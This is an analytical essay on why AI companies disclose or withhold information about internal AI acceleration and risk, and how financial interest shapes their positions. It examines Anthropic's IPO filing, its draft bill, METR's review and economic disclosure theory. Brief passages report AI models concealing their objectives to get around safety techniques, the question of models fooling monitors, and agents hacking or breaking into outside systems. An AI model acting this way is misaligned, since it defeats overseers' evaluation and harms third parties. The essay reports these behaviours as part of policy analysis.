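The regulator has learned every company's figure without forcing anyone to reveal it. Economists call this unravelling. Real companies keep many secrets, so at least one of the theory's conditions must fail.

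### How cost and ignorance protect secrets

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia 1983) drops the assumption that disclosure does a company no harm. An AI company's figure might help its rivals, for example by showing them that a line of research is working. Suppose this harms the company as much as looking 0.75 faster to the regulator would. Companies at 1 still disclose, because otherwise the regulator would take them for 2. The regulator then assumes that any silent company is at 2.5. Disclosing would make companies at 2 look only 0.5 slower, which is not enough to offset the harm of 0.75, so they stay silent along with the companies at 3, and the regulator can no longer tell moderately fast companies from very fast ones.

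A regulator would learn more if it were more suspicious and assumed from the start that every silent company was at 3. Companies at 2 would then gain a full point by disclosing, so they would disclose despite the cost.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) still assumes that disclosure is free, but also that the audience does not know whether a company has the information. Suppose that only half the companies at each speed have measured their acceleration, and that no company can prove it has not. The 30 companies that have not measured it, whose average is 2, have nothing to disclose. Those that know they are at 1 or 2 disclose. The ten that know they are at 3 stay silent, so the regulator sees 40 silent companies with an average of 2.25, and the fastest companies look much safer than they are.

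An AI lab could plausibly claim not to know its own acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still gave a wide range for the company's acceleration. Dye's argument also suggests a reason for a lab not to measure its acceleration well, since nobody can blame it for withholding a figure it does not have.

### Investors and regulators want different news

Both examples assume that companies care only about a regulator, but investors may reward the fast progress that alarms regulators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who faces two such audiences and whose claims nobody can verify. In private, a company would be tempted to exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down to regulators, so neither should believe it. If both hear the same statement, a lie that pleases one hurts the company with the other. When these two effects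 are about equally strong, the company has no reason to lie, so its public statement is credible even though its private ones would not be.

A company can also be less honest when a second audience is listening. It might describe a dangerous incident frankly to a regulator in confidence, but give a vaguer account if investors would hear it too.

When outsiders can verify a company's acceleration figure, what its silence implies depends on whether investors or the regulator matter more to companies. If investors matter more, companies with an acceleration of 3 disclose first, and silence comes to imply an acceleration of 1. But outsiders may not know which audience matters more to a particular company. A company that publishes no figure may be hiding fast progress from regulators or slow progress from investors, or it may never have measured its acceleration.

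### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic is known to have measured its acceleration, so it cannot claim ignorance. It defends withholding information on commercial grounds. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish added a safety argument, saying that helping others go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

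He argues that disclosure would lose Anthropic a commercial advantage and also harm everyone else. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because Anthropic would redact the same passages for either one. It might also redact them if they were embarrassing.

METR's involvement removes some of this suspicion about the redacted passages, because METR read the material and could publish its overall conclusions. But METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, and that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Other researchers cannot check whether METR overlooked a cause of the speed-up.

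Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion, which a company that cared only about looking safe to regulators probably would not have done. However, investors could read the same conclusion as good news. McCandlish said that Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a share offering by June, so the timing does not show which audience it had in mind.

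METR reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other non-public data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In that report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over a false statement in an S-1 or the omission of an important fact, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that the S-1's warnings therefore mean more than Anthropic's earlier ones. Talking about existential risk had long done Anthropic little harm, and had even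 helped it stand out from other labs.

The law gives companies much more reason to fear omitting a risk than listing too many. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list was still unusually long. SpaceX's took up 37 pages by one count, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. But a warning in an IPO filing may be there only for legal protection, so it is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is.

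*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. thezvi complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical matter. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

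Some of the more specific warnings are close to Amodei's own arguments. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, in The New Republic, quotes Anthropic's warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This matters for Huang's rule that a company should pause when it notices its product is unsafe, because Anthropic was telling investors that it might notice too late.

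In his essays, Amodei treats AI's growing role in building its successors as the main reason to slow down. Thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as making the same process the core of its business plan. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company hopes to build AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

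Anthropic also warned investors that using AI to speed up research may make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. CBS News reports that Anthropic also said models could pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

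Anthropic acknowledged that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, TechCentral.ie reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. According to NDTV Profit, the company cited its limited release of Mythos as an example of a safety decision that may have cost it short-term revenue.

**Slowing down alone.** thezvi interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Amodei's September essay made the same distinction, as did a company blog post published in June, days after the confidential filing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in the post Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.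 The company went a little further in November, when it revealed that it had delayed a training run.

Anthropic told both investors and the public about the dangers of AI and the competition, but emphasised them differently to each. The S-1 and the essays could have come from a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but thought it would lose by slowing down alone, or from one that wanted credit for caution while it raced. Readers therefore cannot tell which motive is real by comparing the documents.

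Amodei's public position also created a risk that Anthropic had to disclose. The company warned in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring heightened scrutiny or disproportionate regulatory action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Rodriguez reported that Anthropic had admitted in an IPO filing that it seemed to have crossed its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. A legal duty to disclose may also have prompted this admission. But it came after METR's report, and McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, so Anthropic might have told the public soon anyway.

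### The draft bill and the November essay

Anthropic's proposals for regulation differ more than its descriptions of risk do. In October, Politico published details of a federal bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each lab periodically and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The labs could pay these evaluators directly, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

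The government's power to stop a model was much narrower than in the law Amodei outlined on 30 November:

| Question | Draft bill (October) | Amodei's essay (November) |
|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control | When it poses unacceptable risks |
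| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A regulator |
| Can states go further? | Not on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | Yes, federal law is a minimum |
| Must a lab wait before using a new model to build the next? | No | Yes, for about 60 to 90 days |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that under the bill, the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a more technical objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. To get a court order, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought this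 would probably make an order harder to get than under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He also saw a legitimate reason to limit emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had cause to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

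The bill would also override state laws, which that concern does not explain. In June, Anthropic said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework the company had published that month. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, replied that the bill was weaker than the framework and so, by Anthropic's own standard, should not override state law.

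Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. He promised to revise the section on state laws. He also said some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or federal level.

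The draft may have had no waiting period because pacing was a new idea. That does not explain its treatment of state laws, since Anthropic had published its position on them in June. Cimino's remark about Congress is a better explanation, because Anthropic wrote the draft for lawmakers whose votes it needed, whereas Amodei's essay only had to describe the law he wanted. Anthropic may also have changed its mind after the criticism. The essay does not show how much Anthropic would give up in negotiations, but the next draft it offers Congress could.

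Calvin made the draft one of nine complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei answered him publicly in October. Another complaint was about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from that claim. In September, by contrast, Amodei had treated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as a warning about misalignment. He could reasonably have judged the two differently, since the incidents were not the same. But people tend to judge their own failures more leniently than a rival's, and Anthropic sent this letter to Congress, which could regulate it.

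Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft and the letter better, according to thezvi, but he defended its overall record. He attributed much of what Calvin criticised to a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on other labs. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filters on biological questions and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. He correctly pointed out that he had called in June for the government to have the power to block models, but Calvin objected to how rarely the draft would let the government use that power.

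### Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI

Zuckerberg was more optimistic about AI with Meta's investors in January than he reportedly was with its staff in July. He may have wanted to impress investors, or he may have learned something in the six months between. Meta's formal warnings to investors are also more cautious than his speeches. Its annual report for 2024, for example, warns that its AI initiatives may not succeed.

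Huang gives different audiences much the same message. He favoured pressing ahead with AI both in his statement to Congress and at Nvidia's Washington conference. Nvidia warns in its annual report for its 2025 fiscal year, which ended that January, that problems with the responsible use of its technologies, including AI, could harm its reputation and finances. The warning is about harm to Nvidia, and companies include many such warnings as a precaution, so it does not contradict Huang's view that AI will not end the world by 2030.

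OpenAI has no public S-1 to compare with Altman's essays. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and expects to list by early 2027. American rules require a company to make its draft public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year. He cited AI safety and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". The public filing will show whether OpenAI also tells investors that it wants limits on how capable its products become.

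### Disclosure rules for internal models

Apart from securities filings, most of what the public knows about internal models comes from companies that chose to disclose it. Governments have begun to require more:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must send the state a summary of these assessments, normally every three months, which the state does not have to release to the public. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
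- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which describes how they use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

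Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal models companies should disclose or make public. A company could therefore comply and still leave out the facts an outsider would most want. Their proposal fills this gap with questions in four categories:

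- Capabilities: how does the internal model score on tests of AI research and coding, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running it?
- Usage: what tasks does it do, how long does it work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Safety measures: how does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors?
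- Governance: who can use the model, which uses does the company forbid, and what will it do if the model behaves worryingly?

The questions also cover publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data. Most other researchers count a model as internal only if nobody outside the company has access to it, which would exclude a released model being used to help build its successor.

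The proposal addresses several obstacles economists identified. Companies would publish general summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements, so disclosure would do them less harm. They would report test scores with each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, so a lab could not easily claim it had never measured its models.

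Confidential reports also keep information from investors and rivals. But a company can then describe its progress differently to each audience, so regulators would need the power to check its claims. Charnock and colleagues admit that no arrangement can fully protect a company's reputation if regulators dislike what they find. They also worry that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research, much as McCandlish argued about Anthropic's methods.

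Anthropic's draft bill would replace the state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Bores said the bill was weaker than existing state law on internal use. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had added a "frontier compliance framework" to its own safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, but in his November essay he proposed requiring companies to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start using it internally.

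## Financial interest

Slower AI development would change the income of nearly every company in the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips, Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue from new models to pay for the computing power they have ordered. Jensen Huang, the firmest opponent of a slowdown, argued against it in September as head of Nvidia, the company with the most to lose. This fits the idea that each leader argues for his own company's financial interest. But at most of the other companies, a slowdown could raise or lower profits.

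### How income depends on pace

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the data-centre share at about 93% of sales. Nvidia has also committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, more than three times the figure two quarters earlier. Nvidia would still owe its suppliers if customers bought fewer chips than it expects.

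It is less clear how much a slowdown would reduce chip sales. AI companies use chips to train models and to run them for customers, and Amodei's proposals restrict developing more capable models much more than using existing ones. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, said the September debate had not changed his long-term outlook "in the least", according to Asianet Newsable (2026). He expects demand to last as AI moves from training into commercial products.

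Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it does not need to sell access to the best model. An industry-wide slowdown might give it time to catch up, or it might preserve the leaders' advantage. Outside shareholders have little say in which risk Meta takes, because Zuckerberg controls 60.4% of the votes while owning 13.4% of the company, according to The New Republic.

Anthropic depends more directly on new models. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed,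 so slower growth could leave it short of cash (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Anthropic also told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)).

Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to accept such losses. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. One special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so investors cannot easily force Amodei to put profit first. But he and his colleagues also own shares, and the company still has to pay its bills.

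OpenAI sells similar products and probably faces similar pressures, but it has no public filing from which to compare its commitments.

Musk both competes with Anthropic and profits from its growth. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from his company SpaceXAI, paying about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)).

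| Company | How a common slowdown could hurt it | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Customers need fewer chips, while Nvidia still owes its suppliers | No obvious benefit |
| Meta | The leaders keep their advantage | Meta has time to catch up |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Revenue grows more slowly than fixed costs | Each model sells for longer, and fewer rivals reach the frontier |
| SpaceXAI | Companies that rent its computers need less power | Its own models have time to catch up |

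Only Nvidia has a financial interest that clearly favors one side. If Zuckerberg had supported pacing, critics could have said that he wanted the leading companies to slow down so Meta could catch up. Because financial interest could explain either position, the one he took is weak evidence that it motivated him.

### Danger as advertising

Huang's accusation in September was that labs talk about security problems in order to sell security products. A broader version holds that warnings advertise the models themselves, because customers will assume that an AI able to threaten humanity can also handle their paperwork. The writer Cory Doctorow suggests that the industry and the media may have exaggerated the danger of the recent hacks, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*

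Warnings probably attract some attention and customers. But a company could get this benefit by describing its models as powerful and slightly frightening, without asking for a law that lets the government block them. Frightening claims can also put off businesses, the customers who matter most to Anthropic. A business may hesitate to give an AI agent access to its systems after reading that such agents break into other people's.

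### Regulatory capture and higher costs for rivals

Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often seek regulation because it can limit competition. A rule that keeps out new firms may be worth a great deal to each established firm but cost each customer too little to be worth fighting. One of Stigler's examples is American states' limits on truck weights, which protected roads but also protected railways from competition.

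*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a large lab sells 100 units of AI service at $10 each and spends $8 on each, for a profit of $200. A small lab with the same price and costs sells 10 units and earns $20. A new rule then costs every lab $50. The small lab would lose $30, so it leaves the market. If weaker competition lets the large lab raise its price to $11, it earns $300 before paying for compliance and $250 after, $50 more than it earned without the rule.

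David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia had similarly accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that summer of lobbying for regulatory capture against open source. Amodei answered in an interview that it was an "outrageous lie" to say he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

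Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, makes a narrower objection. He supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote in a post that Asianet Newsable quotes. His objection applies more to the second step of Amodei's September plan, in which frontier companies agree on limits, than to the plan's embedded evaluators.

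The parts of Amodei's plan also differ in how well they fit the theory. Evaluators and audits cost a small lab roughly as much as a large one, so they would be a greater burden on a small lab trying to reach the frontier. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next would most burden the company with the best new model. If open models are only four months behind, a leader that waits three months could lose much of its advantage. A company interested only in keeping rivals out would have little reason to propose that wait. It would have more reason to propose audits and overriding stricter state laws, as Anthropic's draft bill did.

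### Slower turnover to protect margins

A slowdown might also let companies earn more from each model. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and brings in $1 billion a month after running costs. The company breaks even if a better model replaces it after six months, but makes a $3 billion profit if everyone slows down and it sells for nine. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Both companies therefore have reason to want less competition.

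The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, whom Tangermann quotes, argues that big American labs may hope a slowdown will stop smaller rivals from catching up, and that it could help OpenAI "save cash on R&D". Saving cash is a weaker motive for Anthropic. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to unaudited figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article about the company's shares. Anthropic must also pay for much of its computing whether or not it trains new models.

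A lab can sell each model for longer only if its competitors also slow down. If one lab waits and another releases a better model, the lab that waited loses customers and gains nothing. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" that could serve both safety and commercial strategy. But he thought companies have little incentive to slow down individually, and he warned that a coordinated slowdown could raise compliance costs and give open-source AI an advantage. That risk weakens the commercial case for slowing down, because customers would have more time to switch to free models.

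### Distraction from present harms

Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, made this complaint in 2023 when others called for a pause. If lawmakers concentrate on catastrophes, companies may face fewer rules about chatbots that encourage delusions or give dangerous medical advice.

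The New Republic gives some evidence of such an imbalance, though it doesn't accuse Anthropic of planning one. It notes that legislators wrote California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to address catastrophe, and that neither law covers slower harm to ordinary users. Anthropic, meanwhile, admits to investors that nobody yet fully understands how regular AI use affects mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour.

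AI companies can benefit from a gap in the law that they did not create. Legislators may start with catastrophes because fewer people object to preventing them. A better test of the accusation would be whether companies that warn of extinction fight rules on present harms harder than companies that don't. Meta's example offers little support for the accusation, because Zuckerberg plays down the need for a slowdown, yet Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

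### The interests of those who oppose pacing

People who accuse Anthropic of self-interest usually have interests of their own. When Huang told companies in September to "run as fast as they can", he headed Nvidia, which sells them the chips they need to do so. Amodei's support for restrictions that would keep advanced chips out of China also threatens Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for its next quarter assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing to China (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)).

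Nvidia also needs the goodwill of the US government, which decides what the company may export. On 14 September Trump told Huang by telephone, before an audience in Los Angeles, that calls for a slowdown played into China's hands. "You're right. We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang replied. Huang may have believed what he said, but he also had good commercial reasons to agree with the president in public.

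Security companies can profit whether or not AI development slows. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike argued that a slowdown would not remove the danger because "the genie's out of the bottle", and the same argument gives customers a reason to buy his company's products. Arora sells similar products. Sacks is a technology investor, and Gene Munster, the fund manager who thought investors had overreacted to Amodei's essay, held a positive view of AI shares.

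These financial interests don't refute their arguments. The labs would need each other's cooperation to pace development, and that is a real obstacle whoever points it out. But anyone who doubts Amodei's warnings because he might profit has at least as much reason to doubt Huang's reassurances, since Huang's interest in selling chips is much clearer.

### What share prices can show

Investors have money at stake, so share prices might reveal who they think would profit from a slowdown. Economists measure this with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return they would have expected without it:

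abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return apart from the market. Both come from past prices, often over several months. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 2%. The share should fall by 3%, so if it falls by 5%, only 2 points of the fall are abnormal. If the share often moves by 2 points for no clear reason, even this may mean nothing. The method also assumes that the news was a surprise and that nothing else important happened at the same time.

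Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could first react on Monday 14 September. Munster said several major AI stocks had fallen 4% to 8%. Broadcom fell 4.8% that Monday, while CrowdStrike rose nearly 14%.

These changes are not adjusted for the wider market, so some of the falls may have been part of a general decline. Subtracting the market's return would hide part of any effect on AI companies, because they now make up so much of the American market that their own fall would lower its return. Investors were also reacting to more than the essay, since by Monday the heads of rival labs had backed Amodei and Trump was calling fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax".

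Even a clear abnormal fall in chipmakers' shares would not show why Amodei wrote, because chipmakers would lose sales whether labs slowed down sincerely or formed a cartel to protect their profits. Share prices for Anthropic and OpenAI would have been more useful, but neither company had listed its shares.

Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised about $81.3 billion, the most of any share offering on record (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and proposed his law. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% from Friday.

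MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that same day. Funds that copy an index must buy any share that joins it, so it is hard to conclude that investors saw the slowdown as good for Anthropic. The bank Berenberg estimated that such funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month across all the main indexes (Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*).

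The index does not explain everything either. MSCI had announced the addition well in advance, so traders could have bought earlier, and the shares rose roughly 11% on the Friday before the essay (EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026)). Joining an index also doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 (The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026)).

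Other news may have mattered too. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that several banks had started recommending the shares and suggests that the essay eased some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models.

Judging by the opening price in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, only about a third of the day's gain had happened when trading began, although the essay was already public. Investors usually react to simple news within minutes, so other causes probably contributed more to the later gain, though the timing is only weak evidence of this. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, so part of the news was old.

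A proper event study is impossible because Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before 30 November, too few to estimate α or β, and had ranged from $73.85 to more than $115. The essay might have raised the price, lowered it or had no effect. But the 16% rise that day makes it hard to argue that investors thought the delay very damaging.

### Whether such a plot would defeat itself

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that all these stories about corporate plots are false and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He points out that independent researchers are as worried as company leaders, and that Amodei, Altman and Musk gave similar warnings before they had AI companies.

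Events in 2026 support that last point. A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone may get much stricter rules than it wanted, such as the ban Casar and Sanders have proposed on AI too powerful for humans to control. It also gives its critics strong quotations to use against it. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's S-1 describes as central to its plans. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could ask for expensive security standards without mentioning extinction.

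In a separate exchange about American safety rules, Alexander also estimated that testing would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Rules that cheap could hardly keep a serious competitor out. Critics reply that the burden goes beyond evaluators' salaries, because researchers have to wait for approvals and coordinate with the evaluators. That objection is stronger against the rules Amodei now proposes, which include a wait of two or three months.

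The argument works well against a deliberate conspiracy to invent the danger. It is weaker against several other forms of financial influence:

- A policy can be bad for the AI industry and still good for the companies at the front. Anthropic might accept slower growth in return for fewer rivals.
- Leaders can be sincere about the danger while interest shapes the remedy. Amodei's old warnings do not explain why Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws.
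- The warnings have not yet ruined anyone. Anthropic described existential risk to investors and then carried out the largest share offering on record, so a cynical executive could reasonably think the strategy safe.
- Nobody needs to plan anything. Companies whose leaders hold profitable beliefs may simply grow faster and get more attention than others.

Anthropic has also accepted financial losses that are hard to explain by greed alone. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports in her article on the S-1's risk factors that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or look elsewhere. Anthropic may later profit from a reputation for principle, but it could not have known that it would recover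 the loss.

### Lying and motivated reasoning

An accusation of lying needs different evidence from an accusation of motivated reasoning, because only a liar disbelieves what he says. Critics often treat the two accusations as the same.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. The students also predicted what a real judge would award and earned a bonus for accuracy. When they knew which side they were on before reading the case, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both sides had the same documents and the bonus rewarded honest predictions, so lying cannot easily explain the difference. The students seem to have read the evidence in their own side's favour.

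Chief executives have far more money at stake than those students, and they have known for years which side they are on. Several observations could help to tell lying from motivated reasoning:

| Evidence | If the leader is lying | If his reasoning is motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | They contradict his public claims | They agree with his public claims |
| His own investments | He bets against what he says | He invests as though he believes it |
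| Unwelcome evidence | He accepts it in private | He looks for faults in it |
| A change in his interests | His statements change at once | His beliefs change slowly, if at all |

Investments are easy to misread. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to 中财网. Founders commonly sell some shares when a company lists, and the Amodeis sold at the offer price, before the shares rose, so the sales don't necessarily show a lack of faith in the company. Someone might sell out of a sincere fear of catastrophe or only to spread risk. Nvidia's enormous supply orders are somewhat more informative, since they suggest that its managers expect demand to keep growing, but they don't show whether Huang secretly worries about AI.

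How leaders treat unwelcome evidence is a better clue to the influence of financial interest. Anthropic judged Claude's break-ins more leniently than Amodei judged the one by OpenAI's agents. Zuckerberg trusts customers to punish unsafe models, a belief that would require Meta to change little. Both cases fit motivated reasoning better than lying, because Amodei and Zuckerberg could each have defended his view sincerely, but they are only single examples.

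A change in a leader's financial interests would be the best test of whether they influence his position, but Amodei's stated reasons changed in the same direction as his interests. In 2023, when he did not support a slowdown, Anthropic was a young company trying to catch OpenAI. By September 2026, it was among the leaders and had more to gain from keeping its place. His explanation that models have become more dangerous also fits this timing.

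### People who gave up equity

Some people have warned about AI against their own financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He has since put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

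Their choices are strong evidence that they meant what they said. Someone who privately thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to risk so much money, even for the attention and new work that a public resignation can bring. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

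Their sincerity does not make their estimates correct, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Many colleagues with similar information kept their jobs and shares. Some of them may have thought the danger was smaller, while others, like Evan Hubinger, considered it serious and thought they could do more good from inside.

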